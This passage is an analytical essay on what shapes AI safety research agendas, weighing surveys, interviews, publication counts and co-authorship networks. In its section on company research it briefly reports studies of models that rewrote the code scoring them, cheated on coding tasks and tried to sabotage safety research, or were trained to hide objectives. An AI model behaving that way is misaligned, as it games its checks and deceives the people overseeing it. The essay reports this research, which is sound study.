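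Forecasting, another of the four, affects priorities by changing how much time researchers think they have. Somebody who expects human-level AI in three years has little reason to start a ten-year project, and studying the quirks of today's models may seem pointless to somebody who expects it in forty. Ahmed described people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years. She also said that organisations in the community run opinion polls on how many people believe AI will kill everyone, and send the figures to journalists and policymakers. These polls are useful for measuring how far the worry has spread, but they aren't evidence that it is correct.

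Newcomers learn from research papers what an acceptable problem looks like. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, examines how technical experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. Some experiments are existence proofs, in which a model does the feared thing at least once under some conditions. Others build a microcosm, a small version of the dangerous situation, or put a model under stress to see how it behaves. Once researchers have turned a fear into an experiment, a student with ordinary skills can work on it and publish the result.

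Turning a worry into a steady supply of projects could entrench the community's beliefs. But an experiment can also fail to find what its designer feared, so the resulting papers may correct the community's priorities as well as spread them. We can't tell which happens more just by observing that people write such papers.

Ahmed gave an example in which belief seems to have affected how researchers presented their work more than which problem they chose. Some researchers worked on watermarks that would reveal when ChatGPT had written a text. She thought this was a sensible, limited fix, though she wasn't sure whether they had got it to work. She wondered why it had to come with a story about how history would remember the people involved. A company whose product students use to write essays has reasons to work on watermarks whatever its staff believe about the distant future.

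The remaining site the team studied was prize competitions. A prize gets people to work on a question somebody else chose, and even the losers have to learn the vocabulary and literature to enter. Sponsors can also use prizes to invite dissent, as the Future Fund did when it offered money for arguments that would change its views on AI risk. But the sponsor still decides what counts as a good argument, so an entrant who thinks the whole question is badly posed has little chance of winning.

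Together these observations make it plausible that the community shapes what its members study. They show how a view of what matters could spread from one person to another, but they don't measure how many people changed their minds this way.

### Students, friends and grant-takers

By 2023, AI safety recruitment had reached universities. Ahmed mentioned *Washington Post* reporting, partly inspired by her team's work, on AI safety groups that students were starting. Members could move into fellowships and boot camps and then into a job at an AI company, where, she said, they might earn $400,000 working on alignment. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on human values.

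Students who join an AI safety group learn which problems are important before they have done any research. But students who already worry about AI are the most likely to join, and some of them would have ended up in the same jobs without joining. If a popular reading group chose its members by lottery, someone could compare the later careers of those who got a place and those who didn't, but Ahmed's team had no such comparison.

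The people she met also varied in their beliefs. Some wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they just liked the people and didn't agree with all the ideas. Most of her interviewees struck her as very earnest, but not all identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She also told Hendrix about computer science professors who used Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a term. They regarded it as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on AI safety and is now one of its harshest critics, said in the same conversation that some contacts at DeepMind rejected the movement's vision of the future and were just trying to solve particular technical problems.

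If believers, their friends and people who only wanted a grant all work on the same problems, personal belief can't explain every choice. Belief may still explain why the jobs and grants exist, since many founders and donors did believe. An interview with a sceptical engineer at DeepMind might not reveal this, because her reasons could be purely technical.

### Whether the field is too closed

Sympathetic observers as well as opponents complain that AI safety has cut itself off from other researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

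Researchers leave universities partly because of money. Universities produced the first artificial neural networks and many of the methods for training them. Less than a decade ago, according to Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors, which an academic could afford. Yet it was OpenAI that made the breakthrough that led to GPT in 2018, and universities now lack the resources to compete. A researcher who wants to study the most capable models therefore has a good reason to leave, even if she likes academic life.

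Some insiders also have a low opinion of academic work. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues, whose 2026 survey is discussed below, that people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they thought much of the good research had come from elsewhere. Urgency adds to this, since peer review can take months and someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years will be reluctant to wait. According to Transformer, academics also have doubts about the newcomers.

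Ahmed also made a more serious accusation, that the community hides its connections. When she presented her study at Princeton, someone asked whether AI safety researchers disclosed their funding as people now expect of research funded by tobacco companies. She answered that they did the opposite, and that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. If such advice is common and people follow it, a count of papers that acknowledge these links would be too low. She gave no figure for how often they had seen such posts, and a few posts on a large forum could reflect the views of only a few people.

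One reader responded to Transformer's article with counterexamples. Most scholars from MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, publish at a major machine learning conference, and MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest. People behind two opposed accounts of AI's future, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, had worked together closely. The reader also thought the criticism applied much less to governance research.

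These are reasonable points, though they come from one comment without figures. Sponsoring a conference doesn't mean listening to the people who attend it. The reader also said that scholars who don't publish do work that academics find uninteresting, which could itself describe the problem. But collaboration between people with opposite expectations is evidence against the community being closed. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, written by sociologists, also maps who works with whom and finds researchers with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies. These people make the field less isolated from academic computer science, but they don't necessarily bring it closer to sociologists or to the people AI systems affect.

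The critics have an insularity problem too. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to get published. The contributors reviewed each other's work. Reviewers elsewhere had complained that some of the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. Metcalf attributed this to pressure in computing not to criticise the community. He may have been right, but the reviewers may also have had a point. Whether such complaints are fair is harder to judge when supportive reviewers share the contributors' political outlook, and the same is true on a forum where everyone has read *Superintelligence*.

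### What experts disagree about

If a shared culture determined the field's priorities, its senior members should give similar answers about what to do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) offers some evidence from interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what would happen when AI reached human level, how it could go wrong, which research would reduce existential risk the most, and what mistakes the community had made. He asked them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others.

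He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Many of the experts thought the first human-level AI would be a larger, modified version of the language models of the time, but a few thought it would require bigger breakthroughs. The most common catastrophe they described was a takeover by a misaligned AI. Some rejected the assumptions behind that scenario, and others worried more about inequality, instability or people gradually losing control of their institutions. They did not agree on a list of the community's mistakes, although several named insularity.

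At least some people in the field make the outsiders' complaint themselves, which is evidence that the community does more than repeat its founding texts. It is little evidence against the weaker claim that the community decides what its members argue about. Asking which research would most reduce existential risk assumes that reducing it is the aim. The experts could disagree about every answer and still share that aim, and somebody who thought the field should concentrate on discrimination in hiring would probably not have been among the 17. The instruction not to defer also encouraged disagreement, whereas in their ordinary work people do defer, partly because nobody has time to form an independent view of everything.

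The interviews began a few months after ChatGPT's release, when language models dominated the news, and this timing may also have affected the answers. Experts who expected human-level AI to resemble a language model may have been projecting the latest product into the future, or they may have learned something from it, since the success of language models was evidence about which methods work. Interviewing people only once can't distinguish between these explanations. Interviewing the same people before and after ChatGPT's release would at least have shown who changed their minds.

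### How a survey's definitions affect its ranking

Interviews can show researchers' reasons, but a funder with $10 million wants a ranking of research areas. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *Expert Survey*. After reviewing the literature and consulting about 15 experts, they divided technical work on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas in 20 categories. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 did, rating about five areas each on average.

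For importance, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. These are the five areas with the highest scores.

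| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
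| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact ranking of the areas means little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its promise score would have fallen to about 19.8 and it would have ranked third. O'Brien and colleagues warn readers to treat the results as directional. The broader pattern is somewhat more reliable, because six of the ten highest-scoring areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities.

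They also concede that, under their definitions, work that could matter a great deal but is unlikely to produce usable results within two years will score low on tractability. Eight areas were rated very important but not tractable. Some were forms of security engineering, such as controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Others involved understanding models in depth, including how to find information encoded in a model but missing from its answers.

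This is an unusually clear case of present conditions shaping a research agenda. O'Brien and colleagues chose the sum and the period to suit people who have to decide soon where to put their money. If they had asked about $100 million over ten years, some of those eight areas might have ranked higher even if the experts' beliefs about AI were the same. The two-year period also suits the expectation that AI will advance very quickly, so that forecast may have helped determine which areas ranked highly. O'Brien and colleagues were open about all this and listed the eight areas separately, but a funder who reads only the top five won't see them.

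The ranking also leaves out the user studies that critics say the field neglects. O'Brien and colleagues restricted it to technical work on or around the model and deliberately omitted governance and social research, which they suggested for future surveys. Because respondents chose categories that matched their expertise, people who work on cyber capabilities largely determined that category's score. They know the most about the subject, but they also have the most to gain if a funder supports it. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but people would probably give similar answers if asked whether their own field deserves $10 million.

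They ran the survey because they worried that, without guidance, funders and new researchers would crowd into the topics of the most visible laboratories. They cited Merton, who described in 1968 how recognition in science goes mostly to those who already have it. However, they recruited respondents mainly by inviting people whose publications they had cited as examples of each area. This is a sensible way to find experts, but it also favours people whose work others have noticed.

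### What researchers value and what they do

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI safety and ethics researchers value research that collects data directly from people, through experiments, interviews, surveys or fieldwork, but do not do it themselves. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts technical safety researchers as well as people from ethics and policy. Among those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 social research, 25 governance and 10 philosophy or ethical theory.

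Bo and colleagues asked respondents how often they used various methods of studying people, and how much they would use them if they could. In every group and for every type of method, ratings for hypothetical use were higher than ratings for actual use. Respondents also preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies.

The gap between how much research with people respondents want to do and how much they do is real but probably overstated. Saying that a method would be useful is much easier than using it, so the same questions about almost any demanding method might produce a gap. Bo and colleagues didn't ask the equivalent questions about computing, where many academics would surely also like to do more than they can. They acknowledge that those most sceptical of research with people may be missing, especially from the interviews, and argue that the true differences between disciplines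 are therefore larger than the ones they measured. That may be so, but adding sceptics would also lower the average interest in such research and shrink the gap.

The differences between disciplines are more informative about how beliefs affect method. Respondents read about four risks, including programmers losing their skills and an AI causing human extinction, and rated the usefulness of some methods for studying each on a five-point scale. For serious risks that already exist, social researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods. This preference was about 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers have almost no preference (0.09 points) for serious future risks.

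It makes some sense to prefer other methods for future risks, since an event that hasn't happened has no victims to interview. The result also depends on the options offered. For extinction, the methods involving people were expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour from a model and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems. Other methods involving people might have scored differently. Respondents from different disciplines did not differ significantly in how serious they judged the risks to be, which suggests that in this sample they disagreed more about how to study the risks than about what matters.

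Bo and colleagues asked people how much various obstacles had kept them from doing research with human participants, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average, at 2.6, followed by funding (2.3), access to participants (1.8) and lack of collaborators (1.7). Worries about whether their usual journals and conferences would accept the work averaged 1.0, and worries about career opportunities averaged 0.93.

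These low scores count against the simple explanation that researchers avoid studying people because it would harm their careers. The toy model of the graduate choosing between interpretability and a user study included both a career reward and a cost, and these answers suggest that the cost matters more. If so, a funder who wants to change the agenda has an easier task, because paying for participants is easier than changing what researchers admire.

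A lack of time is hard to separate from career concerns, though. One interviewee described a colleague who worked on large-scale studies with human participants but wanted to return to building benchmarks, which are standardised tests for models, because he could finish one with a good result in a few months. He would presumably have blamed a lack of time, but time is scarce partly because researchers need a certain number of papers to get their next job. People who have never tried to run a study with participants also wouldn't know how it would have affected their careers.

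Studies with human participants can cost far more than computational ones. One researcher had a complete proposal for using neuroscience methods to study how people interact with AI, but had to abandon it after losing a major grant. The study would have cost about $300,000. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. The first study was unusually expensive, and the second figure is one person's estimate, which can hardly include salaries. Many online surveys cost much less than $300,000, and experiments on the largest models can cost far more than $1,000. Even so, a doctoral student with a small budget can try several computational ideas for the price of one modest study with participants.

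For some interviewees, the obstacle was someone senior to them. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects. Two others were at institutions whose leaders saw no value in such research. A doctoral student interested in social questions had an adviser who wanted only to raise benchmark scores and achieve human-level AI. The student had given up trying to persuade him and planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research.

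This student's case shows that researchers' priorities are hard to infer from their papers, because the title and abstract may reflect the adviser's priorities while the experiments reflect the student's. Another interviewee, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided studies with human participants because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. Her reason had nothing to do with AI, funding or the future, and a survey of research priorities would not have revealed it.

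These accounts are few and come from volunteers who were probably already interested in research with people. All six of the study's authors do such research themselves. They disclose this, and they took care to report complaints about badly designed human studies as well as complaints about technical ones. The survey averages suggest that most respondents had felt little pressure on their careers, so the student with the hostile adviser is probably not typical.

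### What people can't report about their own choices

Researchers may not know why they chose their problems, although all the surveys and most of the interviews assume that they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. When the experimenters asked whether the position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

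Scientists spend much longer choosing a research problem than people spend choosing stockings, but the experiment shows that a strong influence can be missing from every explanation people give. A researcher at an AI company may sincerely say she chose her problem because it was the most important one, when she chose it because the company's tools made it the easiest to start on. Another researcher, who has read a lot of criticism of the industry, may make the opposite mistake and attribute her choice to the industry's money when she would have done the same work at a university.

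Observing people avoids some of these mistakes but introduces others. Ahmed could see which books circulated and which jobs the careers site advertised without relying on anyone's memory, but she couldn't see what the same people would have studied without those books or job ads. She also criticizes the field and advises policymakers to resist what she calls its manufactured urgency. A sympathetic observer at the same events might have noticed people changing their minds after a good argument.

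The people whose answers would be most useful are hard to reach. Only seven of Bo and colleagues' 93 respondents worked in industry, where an employer's influence should be easiest to detect. About nine in ten of the researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues invited didn't take part. Neither survey sought out people who had left the field. If the student with the hostile adviser had moved to another field, she probably wouldn't have been at the conference where Bo and colleagues found most of their participants, and the average wouldn't have included her low opinion of her career prospects.

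## What counts of published papers show

Published papers show what researchers worked on, though the researchers may not know why they chose those problems. Someone can sort a few thousand papers by topic to see where the effort went, without asking the researchers.

### How to count a field's papers

The result of a count can depend on where researchers look, which papers they include, which topics they sort them into and how they credit a paper whose authors have different employers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched a large preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a preprint only if its title contained one of their safety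 terms and its first author listed one of the three companies as an employer.

Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, which deals with the harm AI systems could cause by interacting with one another. Yet DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well artificial agents cooperate. The search missed this kind of work because a title such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no safety term, and because some of the papers had a first author from elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their count understates what the companies do.

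Sorting the papers causes similar trouble. Delaney and colleagues gave each paper a single topic, although some fitted several. They discuss one 2024 experiment under "power-seeking tendencies", but note that it overlaps with "model organisms of misalignment". In the experiment, a model tried to rewrite the code that scored it. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. That category contained only one paper, so moving another into it would have doubled the count.

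Mistakes also matter with such small numbers. A bug in the code excluded some papers from an earlier version of the study. The corrected version counts 19 interpretability papers, but one passage still lists Anthropic's total as 12 "out of the 17".

### What three AI companies published

The corrected count has 80 papers. Of these, 31 are about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 are about interpretability, 10 are about robustness (keeping a system reliable on unusual or hostile inputs), and 9 are about tests for dangerous properties. The remaining seven topics share 11 papers.

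Delaney and colleagues explain this pattern by three incentives. A company may study safety for its reputation, since customers and recruits prefer a careful developer and an accident would be embarrassing. It may also want to comply with regulation or influence future rules. Finally, some safety research makes products more useful, which is the most directly profitable of the three incentives.

All three favour RLHF. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime. It also makes the chatbot much better at doing what users ask, which is why a technique that began as safety research ended up in commercial products. But the 31 papers on human feedback also include work on "debate", in which two AI systems argue and a human judges between them. Debate is years from practical use, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put less effort into it.

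The incentives explain interpretability less well, because most customers never see it and its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it may owe more to Anthropic's values and history, given how many of the papers came from that company. However, they left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis of incentives, because they weren't sure which topics those values would favour and thought that companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. This is a serious omission in explaining why companies study what they do, because shared belief is the main alternative explanation to commercial incentives.

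### Testing a forecast based on incentives

Delaney and colleagues also used the incentives to predict what companies would study over the next few years. This is more useful than explaining the papers after the fact, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. They named three neglected topics for which they didn't expect the incentives to improve much.

AI companies have several reasons to avoid research on model organisms. Customers rarely care about it, and news that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm the public. The results might encourage regulation, or help a court find the company negligent by showing that it knew its products could be unsafe. Since model organisms are simpler than the best models, studying them also teaches a company little about how to improve its products.

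In multi-agent safety, it may be hard to say who is responsible if systems from several developers cause an accident together, so each developer has less reason to prevent one. Delaney and colleagues still expected the topic to become more relevant as companies released systems that act on their own. The third topic was safety by design, the search for new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example because mathematicians can prove that the risk is below some limit. This work would take years and might mean giving up deep learning, the method behind the companies' current products.

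Companies have kept publishing on model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. Later that year the company released *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research. *AuditBench* (2026), which has authors from Anthropic, is a set of 56 models with hidden bad behaviours on which other researchers can test their methods. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models on wrong answers in narrow subjects, found that the models then misbehaved much more widely, and traced the change to patterns inside them.

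These are examples, not a new count, and someone repeating the 2024 study might classify OpenAI's paper as interpretability. But that study found only one model organisms paper in 31 months, so the number has very probably grown. It is unclear whether model organisms now make up a larger share of company safety research, because research on other topics has surely grown too.

The forecast has therefore done badly, though not as badly as it might seem, because three of the four examples come from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the method and might continue "even if it seems to be against the incentives". But the exception weakens the theory behind the forecast. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar customers, competitors and laws. If one of them does much more of something that these conditions discourage, the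 conditions can't be the whole explanation, and the beliefs of its founders and staff are an obvious candidate for the rest.

A defender of the incentive theory could reply that Delaney and colleagues misjudged the incentives. A company that presents itself as the careful one may gain from alarming results, because they impress recruits and support its case for regulation. Research on models that cheat also became more useful once customers were paying for coding assistants that sometimes cheated. Both replies are plausible, but they came to mind only after the papers appeared.

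The 2024 analysis has the same flexibility. On interpretability, Delaney and colleagues say that companies might avoid the research for fear of prompting burdensome regulation, or might invest in it to be ahead when regulation arrives, so either behaviour would fit. They did predict a direction for model organisms, and the outcome is modest evidence against the view that commercial incentives determine what companies study. Testing their predictions about multi-agent safety and safety by design still requires a new count under the same counting rules.

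### Companies and universities compared

If commercial incentives shape research, companies should study different things from universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to classify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two authors from OpenAI and two from elsewhere counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

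They found that company safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias was now done almost entirely at universities. They say this broadly confirms the findings of Delaney and colleagues. The confirmation is only partly independent, because they used the earlier study's data for some of the papers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

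Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and problems of AI in the real world, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI, not just those on safety, and they come from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts. The table shows the number of papers on each subject after credit has been divided, and their share of each group's output.

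| Subject | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
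| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

The gap between companies and universities is small. To match the universities' rate, the five companies would have needed about 26 more papers in just over five years. The gap comes almost entirely from medicine and misinformation. Without those two subjects, the share is a little over 3% for both groups. The share of papers on accuracy was twice as high at the companies as at the universities, presumably because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up.

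This supports a narrower claim about incentives than the one Strauss and colleagues make. Companies publish relatively more about faults that annoy their customers and relatively less about misinformation, which mostly harms other people. The result for medicine may have a simpler explanation, since three of the six universities have medical schools whose staff write about hospitals regardless of what AI companies do.

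The totals also depend on the search terms. For medicine, Strauss and colleagues list "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could easily miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. If the search missed the same proportion of papers in both groups, the comparison would still be fair, but the low totals would be weak evidence of neglect.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of research on AI in use to commercial motives and a philosophy of existential risk that they say spread through the companies and eventually reached the universities. They don't test either cause. The profit motive may explain why companies write so little about AI in use, but something else has to explain why universities write only slightly more.

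Companies and universities may face different obstacles. Companies have records of how people use their products but also have reasons not to publish what they find, while universities would publish it but don't have the records. Strauss and colleagues make both points, which together would explain why the two percentages are low. Their proposal to give outside researchers access to company records would also test this explanation. If lack of data is the main obstacle for universities, their research on AI in use should then increase.

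Two further results count against the view that companies are the neglectful party. Safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers on generative AI and 12% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to classify the papers on testing, and only 15 to 35% were classed as dealing substantively with systems already in use. That share was about the same for companies and universities.

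### The gap between safety and ethics authors

Ahmed and her colleagues described AI safety as a community with its own reading list and career path. If they are right, its members should mostly write papers with one another. Roytburg and Miller tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), using the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They started with about 102,000 papers and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, written by 20,690 authors.

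The researchers called a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from their safety list, pure ethics if all came from their ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way by combining that author's papers. They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people on the same side, compared with about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to side.

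This is good evidence of a gap, but the method makes the gap look wider than it is. An author's label depends on all of that author's papers, including those written with the co-author at the other end of the link. A joint safety paper therefore moves both authors towards the safety label. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never be co-authors, because their joint paper would have to contain only safety keywords and, at the same time, only ethics keywords.

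Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they shuffled at random. Shuffling can't correct for this problem, because it removes every connection between the labels and the papers. A fairer method would compare each pair of co-authors using labels based only on papers the two didn't write together.

Roytburg and Miller's own labels also suggest a lot of overlap. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed. But one stray keyword was enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% doesn't mean that half of them work in both fields. The separation percentages add up only if every link had a safety or an ethics author at each end, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned the mixed authors to one side.

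Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a general pattern in co-authorship, where a few senior people have a great many co-authors, rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics.

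The more convincing evidence of weak links is the distance between the two groups. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each side could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The gap is measurable but moderate. A useful comparison would be another pair of neighbouring fields where nobody suspects an ideological quarrel, such as computer vision and robotics. The network also can't show whether people read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

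### A narrow field and a broad one

Silva and Oduro (2026) provide the strongest evidence that AI safety research is narrow. Their paper, *Whose Safety?*, examines whether the field deals with harm to Black people. They gathered 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and used language models to classify them by title and abstract, which yielded 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

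Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability has 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and training models to behave as intended has 398. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, while only 1.1% study people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Of the safety abstracts, 11% mention harm to people or social groups. Eight abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities.

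Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, found a broad field that resembles ordinary safety engineering. They mapped which terms appeared together in the 383 papers they reviewed and got four clusters: people, trust and society; controlling agents that learn by trial and error; making classifiers reliable; and defending systems against attack. They argue that it is a mistake to define the field by existential risk.

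The two studies had few papers in common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search on 1 November 2023, but about 85% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers date from 2024 and 2025, when the annual number rose from 160 to 580 and then 1,282. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also searched databases covering many disciplines, while Silva and Oduro used only the main programmes of AI conferences.

Silva and Oduro also defined safety differently from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. They counted as safety any research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put most work on the robustness of narrower systems into a separate category, reliability. Most papers on noisy data and outliers, the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, would have gone there. Silva and Oduro put research on discrimination and other harms to people into ethics,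 so unsurprisingly few of the remaining safety papers mention such harms or study the people who suffer them.

Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because it matches the one in AI companies' safety policies, but they acknowledge that it makes some of the results partly true by construction. They therefore also checked how authors described racial harm, regardless of how their papers were classified. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others had found that safety tools themselves cause harm. For example, filters meant to remove toxic language can disadvantage people who write in African American English, but the researchers who showed this presented it as an ethics problem.

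This check is more persuasive than the count of safety papers that mention race. But it concerns the words researchers use, and a researcher may call a problem "bias" because ethics conferences are the ones interested in it. Silva and Oduro also read only abstracts, which leave out much of a paper's content.

Silva and Oduro largely agree with Roytburg and Miller on which papers count as AI ethics, but the two studies define AI safety differently, so their findings about safety cover different sets of papers. The studies had 4,317 papers in common. Of those that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, Silva and Oduro's initial screening also put 81% in ethics. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, it put only 27% in safety and most of the rest in reliability or general machine learning.

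How concentrated a set of papers looks depends on how finely the topics are divided. Silva and Oduro used 19 safety topics, and the top three covered 72% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues used 11, and their top three covered 75%. If Silva and Oduro had split interpretability into four or five topics, the same papers would have looked more varied.

Silva and Oduro's least expected result is that little of the published research deals directly with catastrophe. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, cover tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI models, biological risks or ways of controlling untrustworthy models. Much the same topics scored highest when O'Brien and colleagues asked experts where more money would help. One would expect more such papers if a preoccupation with extinction determined the agenda.

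Silva and Oduro's count misses some of this research because it leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It contains only three papers on model organisms from all institutions in six years. Companies often publish such work on their own websites or as preprints, so a count of conference papers can't test the forecast about company research either. Concern about catastrophe may also motivate papers on other topics. For example, a researcher may study interpretability in order to catch a deceptive model one day but not mention this in the abstract.

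Shares can also mislead because a topic's share of papers can fall while the number of papers on it grows. Silva and Oduro write that research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents and goals are, "almost disappeared" as it fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so the number on agent foundations actually rose from six to about eight. Its share fell because the number of papers on other topics grew by more than a thousand, which is the kind of change Gieryn's work would lead one to expect.

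Ethics research also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213 over the same period, and its share of all accepted papers rose slightly. Safety research grew much faster and overtook it in 2025. At the machine learning and language conferences, the share for ethics fell to 4.2%, so critics who say that safety has crowded out ethics have a better case there. But the ten conferences together accepted more papers every year, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost a place.

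### What companies don't publish

None of these counts can include research that companies did not publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for not publishing. A description of a defence may help attackers get past it, and a safety method that also improves products may help competitors. Sometimes researchers don't want to put in the effort of writing a paper.

These reasons affect some topics more than others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, but work on resisting attacks often isn't. Suppose a company runs 20 projects on each topic and publishes 16 of the interpretability projects but only six of the others. Outsiders counting papers would conclude that the company cared nearly three times as much about interpretability.

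The same could be true of research on AI in use. A company may read thousands of conversations to find out why its chatbot flatters people, change the training and publish nothing. It has studied the problem, but nobody outside the company can check the result or learn from it. The 4% that Strauss and colleagues report is therefore better evidence of what the public can know than of what companies investigate.

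Secrecy may also be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found that published research on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they mention reports that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities have no chatbot business to protect, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a delay before new papers reach the database.

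### Why a count can't reveal a cause

Even if someone solved all these problems and had a complete list of what every AI safety researcher worked on, the list wouldn't show why they chose those topics. Interpretability might be the most common topic because companies pay for it, because people who fear deceptive machines think it is the best hope, or because a student with free models and a modest computer can finish a project in a few months.

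Comparing companies with universities helps a little, since their incentives differ, but researchers also choose their employers. Someone who wants to study misinformation may stay at a university for that reason, in which case the university's incentives didn't lead her to the topic.

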